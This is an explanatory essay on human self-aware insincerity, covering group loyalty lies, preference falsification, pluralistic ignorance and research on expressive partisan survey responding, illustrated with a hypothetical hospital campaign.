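The same students had probably had to defend feminism against many unfair attacks, and fair criticism can feel much the same to the person receiving it. Their habit of defending the movement had once served them well, but it may have misled them here. They were probably protecting both themselves and their movement, and we cannot separate these motives using this story alone. The story shows that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

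### Closing ranks

A member can protect the cause without lying. The nurse could say nothing about the study, or ask the campaigners to discuss it without reporters present. She could truthfully tell the meeting that the hospitals in the study were larger than theirs, without mentioning that she doubts the difference matters. If she calls the study worthless, however, she is saying something she doesn't believe, and her group defence has become self-aware insincerity. She might move from silence to insincerity in small steps, all for the same reason.

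Hoffman argues in the blog post *Discursive Warfare and Faction Formation* that groups have a reason to push members to endorse implausible claims. Anyone might agree with a sensible claim, so agreeing with an implausible one is a better test of loyalty. He cites an old Chinese story in which a powerful minister presented a deer at court and called it a horse, to see which officials would go along with him. A reader's comment under the post adds that a distorted claim can also help the group if outsiders believe it, as when a charity tries to raise money by exaggerating how urgent a problem is.

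Hoffman offers no evidence for the idea, and it can't be true of every badge of membership. In the United States, the belief that humans are warming the climate marks people as belonging to one side, and the evidence supports it.

Publicly defending the group's position may also change what other members believe. In 2003, Michael Norton and colleagues published three studies of what they called vicarious dissonance, the discomfort of watching a member of one's own group act against their beliefs. Students who learned that a fellow member had agreed to speak in favour of an unpopular university policy became more favourable to it themselves, especially if they identified strongly with the group. This happened even when they never heard the speech, so its arguments can't have persuaded them.

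If this is right, the nurse's friends might come to believe the campaign's claim more firmly because she agreed to defend it against her own judgement. The vicarious effect was strongest when the speaker seemed to have chosen freely. But when 39 laboratories tested ordinary dissonance, free choice made no difference to people's own attitudes, so the vicarious effect should be tested on the same scale.

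## Self-aware insincerity: its forms and motives

The nurse who accepts the study but calls it worthless is disputing something she believes. People can also be insincere about an argument while believing its conclusion. Suppose another campaigner, a retired teacher, believes the unit should stay open but keeps defending it with an argument he knows is bad, quoting a survival rate that he knows the hospital has since corrected.

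In both cases, the speaker has to know that she is misrepresenting what she believes. A campaigner who repeats an old figure because she never heard about the correction is only mistaken. A nurse who thinks a study is probably right but tells a meeting she is sure it's wrong is insincere, because she knows she isn't sure.

Self-aware insincerity is slightly broader than lying. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) defines a lie as a false statement of fact that the speaker knows is false. If the nurse repeated the campaign's claim while believing it was false, and it turned out to be true, she would be insincere but would not have lied under this definition.

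### Five forms, and whom they deceive

| Form | How it might look in the campaign | Whom it deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity under pressure | The nurse agrees that the study is flawed because everyone at the table has just said so | Her friends, about what she thinks |
| Lying for the group's good | She tells a reporter that the study is flawed, to protect the campaign | The reporter and the readers, about the study |
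| Cheering for one's side | She shouts at a rally that the managers have never told the truth about anything | Hardly anyone, if the crowd takes it as a show of support |
| Provoking | A bored teenager posts on the campaign's page that the town needs no hospital at all | People who reply, because they think he wants a discussion |
| Arguing in a known role | She defends the unit in a college debate after a coin toss decides the sides | Nobody |

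Psychologists call a lie told for the good of one's own group a blue lie. Unlike a white lie, which usually spares the feelings of the person who hears it, a blue lie often harms that person. Genyue Fu and colleagues reported in 2008 that among Chinese schoolchildren aged 7 to 11, the older ones were more likely to lie to hide their own group's cheating. Fellow members who know the truth may admire the liar for taking a risk on their behalf.

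Cheering can still mislead people outside the group. A pollster who records the nurse's remark about the managers as her considered opinion has misunderstood it, and researchers disagree about how many survey answers are cheering.

Arguing in a known role fits the definition of insincerity but does no harm by itself. Joshi's *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents* describes a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that all human reasoning works a little like a lawyer's. Each person collects arguments for one side, and the truth emerges when the two sides argue. But a court has lawyers on both sides, and the judge knows whom each represents. If the nurse argues like a lawyer at a meeting where only campaigners are present, nobody makes the opposing case, and her listeners think they are hearing a nurse's honest opinion.

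### Private views and public ones

The economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification, set out in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), is about conformity under pressure. In his account, everyone has a private view and a public one. People choose the public one by weighing the discomfort of pretending against what others will do to them if they speak honestly.

Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences don't like doing it, though it is harder on some than on others. Joshi lists several problems with pretending: other people may notice, the speaker has to keep track of who is listening and which story they have heard, and people who think of themselves as honest feel uncomfortable. Some avoid these problems by coming to believe what they say.

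The danger of speaking honestly depends on how many others are already doing it. Kuran therefore gives each person a threshold, the number of open dissenters she needs to see before she will join them. Suppose ten campaigners have read the merger study and privately accept it, and have the following thresholds.

| Campaigner | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
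| Dissenters needed first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Never speaks |

A speaks up at the next meeting. B and C would each join if they saw two dissenters, but they see only one, so they stay silent. The campaign appears to have nine loyal members and one dissenter.

Suppose a patient's story moves B slightly, lowering her threshold from 2 to 1. B joins A, and two dissenters are enough for C. Three are enough for D and E, five for F and G, and H and I follow. Nine of the ten now openly accept the study, although only B's threshold has changed.

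A bigger change in someone else's threshold might have had no effect. If campaigner I's threshold had dropped from 8 to 2, A would still have been the only dissenter. With no change in thresholds, B and C would have seen two dissenters if a stranger at the back of the room had agreed with A, and the same nine campaigners would have ended up speaking.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses this mechanism to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can collapse after the opposition starts to look slightly larger. He later applied the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, arguing that people who concealed their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

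The theory is better at explaining why such events surprise people than at predicting them. Nobody can see the thresholds beforehand, and afterwards one can always imagine a set of thresholds that would have produced what happened. A sudden collapse also doesn't show how many people had been pretending. An eleventh campaigner who still believed in the unit might join the nine to avoid standing alone with J, and she would then be falsifying her preferences in the other direction.

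### What students say when others may be listening

The theory requires that people change what they say when others can hear. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested this by asking students at two California universities to rate their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects, such as removing statues of Confederate leaders. Students were randomly assigned either to be promised anonymity or to receive hints that fellow students might see their answers.

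In Braghieri's 2021 draft on the Santa Barbara campus, the second group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students there considered more acceptable. This shift is modest, about 0.7 points if the standard deviation were three points. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, so the gap between them and liberals was one and a half times as wide in private as in public.

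A shift like this need not leave listeners any worse informed. If every student adds two points to her real opinion in public, anyone who knows this can subtract two and recover it. But if only some students add two points, a public 7 could be an honest 7 or an inflated 5, and the listener can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and distinguishes it from pooling, in which people with different opinions all give the same acceptable answer. In his model, a student chooses her statement to maximise

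susceptibility × sensitivity of the topic × share of peers who will hear × the opinion they will attribute to her − cost of misstating her view

Higher numbers represent more acceptable opinions, and susceptibility is how much a student cares about her image. Scrambling occurs because students differ in susceptibility.

Braghieri measured the loss by how well students' statements predicted their background and their choices in tasks with something at stake. The public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than the private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, Bocconi. Other students only partly corrected for this. In the draft, they estimated the average shift fairly well, but most failed to identify political ideology as the main factor in who shifted. Many wrongly guessed that white or male students would shift most.

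The experiment shows that an audience changes what students say as a group, but not which of them were pretending. A student who expects her classmates to read her answer might sincerely think harder about how a policy affects them. Both campuses lean strongly to the left, so students on a conservative campus might shift in the opposite direction.

### When most people privately agree

Kuran's theory also implies that people can be badly wrong about what their neighbours think. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold an opinion but believe that most others don't.

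Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers offered a prize for the closest guess of how many others in the room had agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low.

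The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of those who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The information made no difference to the other men, as we would expect if fear of disapproval had kept the underestimators from signing up.

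Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for jobs outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The husbands reported these figures, and the study was too small to show whether more wives actually had jobs.

The men might have claimed to support women's work only because it seemed the right thing to tell a researcher. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and let half of them answer indirectly. These men said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and some lists included the statement about women working. Comparing the average counts for lists with and without that statement gave an estimate of 80% support, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly. In this survey, 92% underestimated other men's support.

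The researchers did not ask the men's own opinions again after giving them the figure, so it may have persuaded some of them rather than letting them act on what they already thought. Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is also easier than helping one's own wife find a job, and only about a third of the informed men gave that help. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns for questions about the effects on family life.

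Most of these men reported that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who rarely discussed it were much more mistaken than those who often did. Silence can apparently produce the same false picture as insincerity, so few of the men need to have lied. In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, Joshi draws the hopeful conclusion that a single dissenter can make a large difference. In the campaign example, this is true of B but not of A.

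### When the audience knows

Preference falsification works only if listeners believe it. But some speakers say things that their supporters know to be false, and the supporters like them for it.

Hahl and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of lie. The first concerns facts that only the speaker is in a position to know, as when Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky. The liar wants to be believed and so outwardly respects the rule against lying. The second, which they call a common-knowledge lie, concerns facts that anyone can check, and listeners know that the speaker knows the claim is false. This kind openly breaks the rule. It can look courageous to people who think those in charge enforce the rules unfairly, because the speaker has given up any chance of being accepted by the establishment.

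They tested the idea with about 800 Americans online, who read about an invented student election fought over a campus alcohol ban. A fake personality test matched each participant with one of the candidates. The candidate who opposed the ban either accurately criticised the research behind it, or told a lie that participants could recognise and insulted women. In the first experiment he was an outsider, and some participants read that the student president put his own interests first. In the second he belonged to the established group, and some read that the college was favouring newcomers. The table shows how authentic he seemed, out of 7, to participants matched with him.

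| What participants read about the system | Honest candidate | Lying candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, self-serving president | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Outsider, conscientious president | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Established group, college favours newcomers | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Established group, college respects tradition | 4.72 | 3.68 |

The liar gained only when his supporters had a grievance. Even then they didn't see him as nicer, and in the first experiment they rated him slightly less considerate than the honest candidate. People who voted for Trump in 2016 and those who voted for Hillary Clinton responded alike, which suggests that the reaction is not limited to one party.

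The lie and the insult appeared together in these comparisons, although the first experiment also tested each alone and found a weaker effect. Reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary college is very different from following a national election, and Scientific American reports that the political scientist Diana Mutz was hesitant to generalise from the experiments.

Hahl and colleagues also surveyed voters shortly after the 2016 election about Trump's claim that the Chinese had invented the concept of global warming. About 69% of the Trump voters rated it highly false, but the researchers had just told them that it was untrue, and the sample did not represent Trump voters as a whole. On average, those voters leaned only slightly towards seeing the claim as a way of defying the elite.

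In six later surveys, the same team showed American voters false statements that politicians had made, along with a fact-checker's verdict (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024, *When Truth Trumps Facts*). They asked whether each statement rested on objective evidence, and whether it was true in a broader sense. According to MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation*, Trump's supporters rated his statements 3.96 out of 7 for objective evidence, about 1.15 points higher than other voters did, and 5.2 for the broader "moral truth", compared with 2.2 among other voters. Biden's supporters showed a similar gap over his false claim that vaccines stopped people from spreading COVID-19. In both parties, voters held politicians they disliked to a stricter factual standard.

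Ethan Poskanzer, one of the researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder that many people support such politicians without believing their false statements, because the statements serve goals they share. The ratings fit this, but 3.96 is about the middle of the scale, so plenty of supporters seem to have thought the statements had some factual basis. Ordinary motivated reasoning probably accounts for part of the result.

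A voter who tells a researcher that a claim is false but that it sends the right message is not being insincere either, since she has said what she thinks. She becomes insincere if she repeats the claim to a neighbour as fact. Even if everyone at a rally understands that the claim is only a gesture, people who hear it second-hand, like the neighbour, may believe it.

### Sartre's description

In *Anti-Semite and Jew*, written in 1944, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that anti-Semites know their answers are absurd. He thought they enjoyed giving them because only their opponents felt obliged to use words responsibly. In his view, they wanted to intimidate and unsettle people, not to persuade them, and if someone pressed them too hard they would fall silent and imply that the time for argument had passed.

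Sartre's account of anti-Semites is an early description of people who defend a position with arguments they know to be bad. Their hatred can still be entirely sincere. He treats anti-Semitism as a passion that people choose, and on that view refuting their reasons would not change the hatred, because it was never based on those reasons.

Sartre gives no way of checking what these people knew. He describes a type of person from the outside, and the behaviour has other explanations. Someone who has picked up a prejudice from his parents may give ridiculous reasons for it because he has never had to defend it, and he may fall silent out of embarrassment. Sartre also says that they act in bad faith. The term usually means arguing with a hidden aim, but in his philosophy it means deceiving oneself, so it is unclear how much he thought they knew.

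In a passage that Joshi quotes, Nietzsche took almost the opposite view. He thought the respectable people of his day were incapable of an honest lie, since that would require them to know what was true and false in themselves. Neither philosopher offers evidence about how many people fit his description.

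## How much professed belief is insincere

Political scientists have tried to estimate how many people profess beliefs insincerely, mostly by asking Americans about facts that reflect well or badly on a party, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Democrats and Republicans often answer such questions differently, but some may only be supporting their side, in which case the two groups disagree about the facts less than the polls suggest.

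Expressive responding means giving survey answers that favour one's side more than one's underlying perceptions do, for whatever reason. Suppose a pollster asks three members of the hospital campaign whether the hospital's waiting times rose last year. Waiting times fell, but all three say they rose.

The first campaigner has seen the figures but says the opposite to make the managers look bad. This is **misreporting**, also called partisan cheerleading. The second hasn't seen the figures. He thinks of a neighbour who waited six hours, forgets his own quick visit, and concludes that waits must be getting longer. This is **congenial inference**, in which people form an answer on the spot from biased recall and judgement. The third knows nothing about waiting times but makes an honest guess, reasoning that managers who want to close a good unit are probably bad at everything else.

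Bullock and Lenz (2019) point out in their review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, that honest guesses like the third campaigner's can produce the same gap between parties as the other two kinds of answer. Only the first campaigner is insincere, but the pollster would record the same answer from all three.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers most often test for expressive responding by offering randomly chosen respondents money for each correct answer. If the paid respondents' answers differ less by party than the unpaid respondents' answers, some of the gap between parties among the unpaid respondents was probably expressive.

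Bullock and Lenz describe two sets of experiments from 2015 that popularised offering people money for correct answers. In one, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked about economic facts such as the price of gas and the size of the federal debt. People were 12 percentage points more likely to make a mistake that flattered their own party than one that flattered the other. Payments of $1 or $2 for each correct answer cut this gap to 6 points. In the other, John Bullock and colleagues placed answers on a scale from the most Democratic to the most Republican. A lottery worth about 17 cents per correct answer cut the distance between the parties' average answers from 12% of the scale to 5%, and direct payments of up to $1 cut it from 15% to 6%.

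Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know". That answer made up 15% of responses when it was available but earned nothing, and 46% when it earned a smaller sum than a correct answer. At the highest rates, $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know", guessing was worth more on average only for someone with more than about a one in three chance of being right, and the gap between the parties disappeared. Bullock and Lenz conclude that many people know that they don't know the answers but won't say so in an ordinary survey. They therefore think people probably rarely believe one thing with confidence while saying another.

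Payment can mislead researchers. People might look up the answers, so the experimenters set time limits. Republicans might also assume that the researchers are liberal and give the answers they think the researchers want. If so, payment should have cut the gap most on questions whose true answers favoured the Democrats. But it cut the gap by 12 points when the truth favoured the Republicans and by 7 when it favoured the Democrats, although only seven questions clearly favoured either party.

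This second worry is more serious for rumours and conspiracy theories. Someone who thinks the official account is a lie may repeat it to earn the money, in which case the payment causes the insincerity it was meant to remove.

Payment also can't show why people change their answers. It would give the first campaigner a reason to stop lying, but it might also lead the second to search his memory more fairly and the third to question her rule about bad managers.

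### Requests, first questions and lists

Researchers can ask people to set their feelings aside and report what they believe, which gives them no reason to look anything up. In the experiments by Prior and his co-authors, asking worked as well as offering $2, but Bullock's team found no clear effect, and neither did Adam Berinsky in two other studies. Someone who enjoys disparaging the other party may well ignore a polite request, so a request's failure to change answers is weak evidence that the answers were sincere.

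Another method assumes that people sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. Graham and Yair give the example of a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*. A customer who can rate only the food may mark it down because of the service. If the form asks about the service first, she can complain there and rate the food fairly.

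In four online surveys, 10,614 people in the United States and Israel classified statements as fact or opinion. Earlier research had found that people tend to call statements they agree with facts and statements they reject opinions. Some respondents could first say whether they agreed with each statement or thought it accurate. Comparing them with the rest suggested that expressive responding had inflated the differences between political camps by about 50 to 60% in the United States and 30% in Israel.

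However, the answers did not become noticeably more accurate. Some people had known the right classification and hidden it, while others had given the right one only because it suited their side. With any of these methods, then, less partisan answers are not always better informed. A first question can also mislead by bringing up things people would not otherwise have considered, or by making the second question's meaning clearer.

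Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, studied belief in the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. They used a list experiment, the method Bursztyn's team tried with Saudi men. One group said how many of four statements they agreed with, such as that they had voted and that the Green Party had come close to winning. Another group saw the same four statements and a fifth, that Joe Biden had won only because of voter fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46, which implies that about 28% agreed with the fifth.

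Among Republicans, the list experiment estimated that 52.7% held the belief, compared with 55.0% who professed it when asked directly. But the margin of error on the difference was about plus or minus ten points, so the experiment could have missed a fair amount of lying. Opposite kinds of insincerity can also cancel out, if some people claim a belief only when they can be identified and others admit to it only when they can't. A list also hides answers only from other people, so it may not change what someone says if she lies for her own satisfaction.

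### A photograph of a crowd

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a question that people could answer by looking at two photographs. After his inauguration in 2017, Donald Trump claimed that it had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, although photographs showed the opposite. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled pictures of the two crowds and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats.

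Congenial inference can't easily explain this, because nobody had to remember or infer anything. Some wrong answers were probably careless, since 4% of Democrats also gave them, so about 11% may be a better estimate of the share of Republicans who answered wrongly to show support for Trump. But Schaffner and Luks argued that more people would have given the wrong answer if more had known about the controversy.

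Ross and Levy published a replication in 2023, and the two studies together are strong evidence that some people knowingly give false answers. But both concern the same pair of crowds. The method works only for claims so absurd that researchers can assume nobody sincerely believes them, and few political claims are that absurd.

Researchers can also check survey answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting during the 2020 campaign, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted, and compared their answers with the records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post said that they usually voted in person. Some might have misremembered, though this is less likely for people who had voted the same way in all four elections the researchers examined. This method works only for things that somebody has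 recorded. It also shows only that people misdescribe their own behaviour, which may be easier than denying a public fact.

### What the experiments add up to

In pooled raw data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19% of the scale in ordinary survey conditions. In conditions designed to reduce expressive responding, the gap was about 14%, roughly a quarter smaller.

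On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 19 points might mean that 60% of one party and 41% of the other say yes. If the gap shrinks to 14 points and both parties move by the same amount, those figures become 57.5% and 43.5%. One person in forty in each party has then changed their answer, not counting changes that cancel out.

The average also hides differences between the methods.

| Method | Fall in the gap between parties | Could it also make people think more fairly? |
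|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | About 6 points, a third of the gap | Yes |
| Requests for honesty | About 2 points | Yes |
| Asking the question people want to answer first | About 2 points | Unlikely |
| List experiments | None detected | Unlikely |
| Beliefs too implausible to hold | Strong evidence, from one pair of crowds | Unlikely |
| Checks against records | Strong evidence, from one study | Only if people misremember |

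Evidence for expressive responding is strongest in the rows on economic conditions, guns, immigration, minor news stories and ways of voting, and weakest in those on COVID-19. Researchers used different methods on different topics, so nobody can tell how much of this difference is due to the topic and how much to the method. Only three experiments randomly assigned some people to payment and others to a request, and payment was clearly better in only one of them.

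With more data, the pooled estimate is that payment narrows the gap by about a third, which is less than the early experiments suggested. In 2019, Bullock and Lenz knew of nine experiments that tried to make people answer more accurately, six of which had at least halved the gap. They thought at least half of the gap might therefore come from some form of motivated answering, since stronger treatments might have narrowed it further. The later data give no convincing sign that larger payments have larger effects.

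The gap between the parties is also modest. Across the 242 questions in the pooled studies, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers correlated at 0.81 in ordinary conditions and 0.86 with the treatments. The two parties mostly gave high answers to the same questions and low answers to the same questions, even though researchers had picked many of these questions because they suspected bias.

### Lying or biased thinking

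A quarter of the gap may understate how much people misreport their beliefs, since some treatments were probably too weak to stop all expressive responding. It may also overstate misreporting, since payment could have made people like the second campaigner think more fairly. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for misreporting.

The pooled data give little support for the idea that the treatments affect strong partisans most. Both explanations predict this, because strong partisans should enjoy cheering for their side more and should also be more prone to biased thinking. The gap shrank by 17% of its original size among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. The effects were also no larger among graduates, and if anything slightly smaller, although education was expected to matter because people must know which answer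 helps their side before they can favour it.

Misreporting and congenial inference predict the same pattern, and it didn't appear, so these comparisons don't favour either explanation. They do count against the idea that the people who sound most partisan in surveys are the most likely to be pretending.

A better approach is an experiment in which only one of the explanations could produce the result. Khanna and Sood told people about the payment only after they had read the question, so that any biased first reaction could occur before the money discouraged lying. This works only for the first question, because people then expect payment for the rest. Peterson and Iyengar let people choose which sources to consult before answering. Payment did not change which sources they chose, but it reduced the gap in their answers by about a third. This suggests misreporting, since people trying to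 be fairer might have chosen different sources, but they could also have read the same sources with a more open mind.

### Stolen elections and invented scandals

The pooled studies mostly concern facts such as unemployment figures, and sincerity may differ for a party's most prominent falsehoods. Graham and Yair tested whether people who said fraud had decided the 2020 election believed it. They ran four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with 13,897 completed responses in all.

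They tried two requests for honesty, one of which added that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe to say something good or bad about those involved. They also let people say first that some fraud had occurred, or that electing Biden was the wrong decision. None of this reduced Republicans' belief in the claim, and neither did the list experiment.

Researchers couldn't pay people for correct answers about fraud in the 2020 election, because believers would not accept the researchers' idea of what was correct, so they let people bet on future events. In late November 2020, when Trump was predicting that evidence of fraud would overturn the result, 26.6% of Republicans said he would still be president on 21 January. When they chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay only if their prediction came true, 20.9% bet on Trump. About a fifth of those who had predicted his success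 changed their answer when money was involved. The following July, 14.9% of Republicans predicted that he would return to office by the end of August, as did 14.5% of a comparable group with a $500 draw.

The stakes were low. With one prize among all the participants, a winning ticket was worth perhaps ten cents on average, which someone might give up for the pleasure of backing her side. But a lottery worth only about 17 cents per answer more than halved the gap in Bullock's experiment. The bets also tested predictions that followed from the belief in fraud rather than the belief itself, so somebody could sincerely think the election was stolen and still bet that Trump would not get it back.

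Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim was sincere. But only about half were confident enough to choose "definitely" over "probably". Those who did mostly gave a similar answer when asked again, unlike people who had endorsed Trump's earlier claim about illegal votes in 2016.

Berinsky found similar results for an older rumour, that Obama was a Muslim. In an ordinary survey, 44% of Republicans agreed with it. When Berinsky offered other Republicans a survey five minutes shorter if they said it was false, 42% still said it was true.

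In *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) made up false stories so that earlier exposure could not affect people's answers. Over eight rounds of surveys during and after the 2020 campaign, they asked the same people whether they had come across these stories and believed them. Some stories attacked the respondent's own party and others attacked the opposing party. People who answer to support their side, rather than to report what they believe, should claim to have heard and believed stories attacking the opposing party much more often. Belief and claimed exposure were similar for both kinds of story, which the researchers take to mean that such expressive responding is relatively rare. Partisan bias in the answers grew modestly as the election approached, and Republicans and Democrats differed little.

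This test can't detect every kind of cheering, because endorsing a story that nobody has heard of is a poor way to show loyalty. Repeating the claim that an election was stolen shows clearly which side you are on, but Graham and Yair found little cheering on that question as well. Neither study supports the idea that most people who endorse political falsehoods are insincere.

### The economy after an election

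Americans' opinions of the economy reverse when the presidency changes hands, and the reversal after Trump's return to office was unusually large. The economy rarely changes that fast, which raises the suspicion that some of these opinions are insincere. In April and May 2025 Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, asked more than 2,800 people to predict unpublished official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation, so nobody could look up the answers. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Among people who could earn $2 for a correct prediction, the difference was 0.38, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

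Graham also examined how the money affected people's thinking. Those who could earn it took longer and more often left the survey page, apparently to look for information, but the reasons they wrote down were much the same as everyone else's. They seem to have tried harder but still disagreed. Graham told Dolan that the gap appears mostly genuine, though the study can't rule out a small expressive effect.

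In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) conclude that most of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about future inflation is cheap talk, meaning that people state beliefs they don't hold because they lose nothing by it. They asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year, in September 2024, before the presidential election, and again in March 2025. Some were offered up to $10 for an accurate forecast, to be paid a year later. By one measure of the distance between the two parties' full sets of forecasts, the offer reduced the gap by 75% before the election and 66% after it.

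| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Democrats' median | Republicans' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy | 14.90% | −1.59% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Payment for accuracy | 6.32% | −0.55% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Payment cut the gap between the two parties' average forecasts from about 16 points to 7, but the gap between their medians only from 3.2 to 2.0. Much of the effect therefore came from a minority with extreme forecasts, and typical members of the two parties were not very far apart even without payment.

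Some of the extreme forecasts may have been careless rather than partisan. In September 2024, payment also lowered the average forecast of independents, who have no party to support, from 8.44% to 3.41%. Partisanship does seem to have played a part, because supporters of the party out of power responded most to payment in both rounds. But payment could have made angry people calm down and think, as well as making insincere partisans tell the truth. Rholes and Wabitsch assume that whatever disappears when accuracy is paid for was insincere, so their design can't separate the two effects.

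These studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Graham asked for figures that would be published soon, while Rholes and Wabitsch asked for a forecast a year ahead, which unpaid respondents could guess at wildly.

### What people do with their money

Behaviour might show whether people mean what they say. If Democrats really expected a boom whenever their party won, they might spend more after a victory. Gerber and Huber reported in 2009 that partisans did adjust their spending this way, but McGrath later traced the result mainly to unusual figures from one state in one year.

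In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026) offer an explanation of why people's spending might not match their views of the economy, even if those views are sincere. In surveys covering 12 presidential elections since 1980, partisans' expectations about the national economy reversed when the party in power changed, but their expectations about their own finances stayed about the same. People mostly base their spending on their own finances, so a Republican could expect the economy to do badly under a Democrat and still buy a car. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) similarly found that, in daily Gallup polls, politics influenced answers about society more than answers about personal finances.

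Koh and colleagues usually had to infer which party people supported from characteristics such as age, education and region, because their surveys seldom recorded it. When they could check, the inference was right only 57% of the time, so they could easily have missed small party differences in what people expected for themselves.

In other areas people do act on their partisan beliefs, even to their own disadvantage. Bullock and Lenz cite research finding that Republicans were less likely to enrol in health insurance under Obama's reforms, and that investment fund managers favoured companies run by members of their own party, which lowered their returns. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisan statements are mostly insincere, but they don't prove that any particular survey answer was sincere, and loyalty alone might explain the investments.

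### Which answer is the real one

The results of the 2015 experiments seemed hopeful. If paying people a few cents removes more than half of their disagreement, they probably know more than they admit and could still vote based on what they know.

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, consider the evidence for insincere answers on divisive subjects limited and ambiguous. When payment or a request changes people's answers, Malka and Adelman think it is often because people can swap one factual claim for another to justify a loyalty that hardly changes. A Republican who gives up the claim that unemployment rose under a Democrat might say instead that the new jobs are badly paid, and still vote the same way. On this view, we learn little about what the person will do from finding out that the first claim was insincere.

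This is a good argument about predicting votes, but it doesn't show that people believe the claim, because someone who votes as if she believed it may still know that it is false.

Kahan objects to paying people for correct answers. Nobody pays ordinary citizens to be right about climate change, but their friends do reward them for agreeing, so he regards paid answers as artificial and unpaid answers as a sample of how people reason in daily life. Whether he is right depends on why payment changes people's answers. If it makes them think more fairly, the unpaid answers do show how they usually think, and paying them hides the bias that researchers want to measure. If it stops them from lying, the paid answers are closer to what they believe, and they may well rely on those beliefs when something practical is at stake.

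Differences between topics may matter as much as this dispute. In *Do you really believe that?*, Farjam and Bravo (2024) asked 902 Americans how far they agreed with a statement about global warming or about race and crime, then paid them for accurate estimates of related official figures. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether temperatures had risen drastically, but their paid estimates of the rise did not differ significantly. On race and crime, both their opinions and their paid estimates differed.

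The result on warming doesn't show that anyone misrepresented a belief, since people can agree that temperatures rose by two degrees and disagree about whether that is drastic. Farjam and Bravo also paid participants to guess the estimates of someone from the other party, and on warming they overestimated the difference.

### From surveys to arguments

Nearly all of this evidence is American, including all 44 studies in the pooled data. The main exception is Graham and Yair's work in Israel, where the effect was smaller. American politics has two large parties that disagree about many facts, so people there can easily use a survey answer to support their side. People in countries with several parties, or members of a church or profession, may have less reason to do this, or may do it on other questions.

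People may be insincere more often at a campaign meeting than in an anonymous survey. Most respondents in these studies sat alone at a screen, with no friend or opponent to see their answers, whereas the nurse's audience will remember what she says. Braghieri's students gave more socially acceptable answers when they thought others might see them. However, the nurse's opponents can also question her, and lying is harder when someone asks for reasons.

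The techniques also measure only whether people sincerely hold a belief, not whether they sincerely accept the arguments they give for it. The retired teacher who defends the hospital unit with a survival rate he knows to be out of date would pass all of these tests, because he sincerely believes that the unit should stay open. Counting people like him would require asking what they think of their own arguments, which researchers rarely did in these studies.

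## Between belief and pretence

The retired teacher has read the hospital's correction, so he is insincere the first time he quotes the old survival rate. If he quotes it at every meeting for a year, he may gradually forget the correction. He would then be mistaken rather than insincere, but nobody, including him, could say on which day that changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who deliberately deceives herself. She destroys the records of her wrongdoing and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and the diary convinces her that she is innocent.

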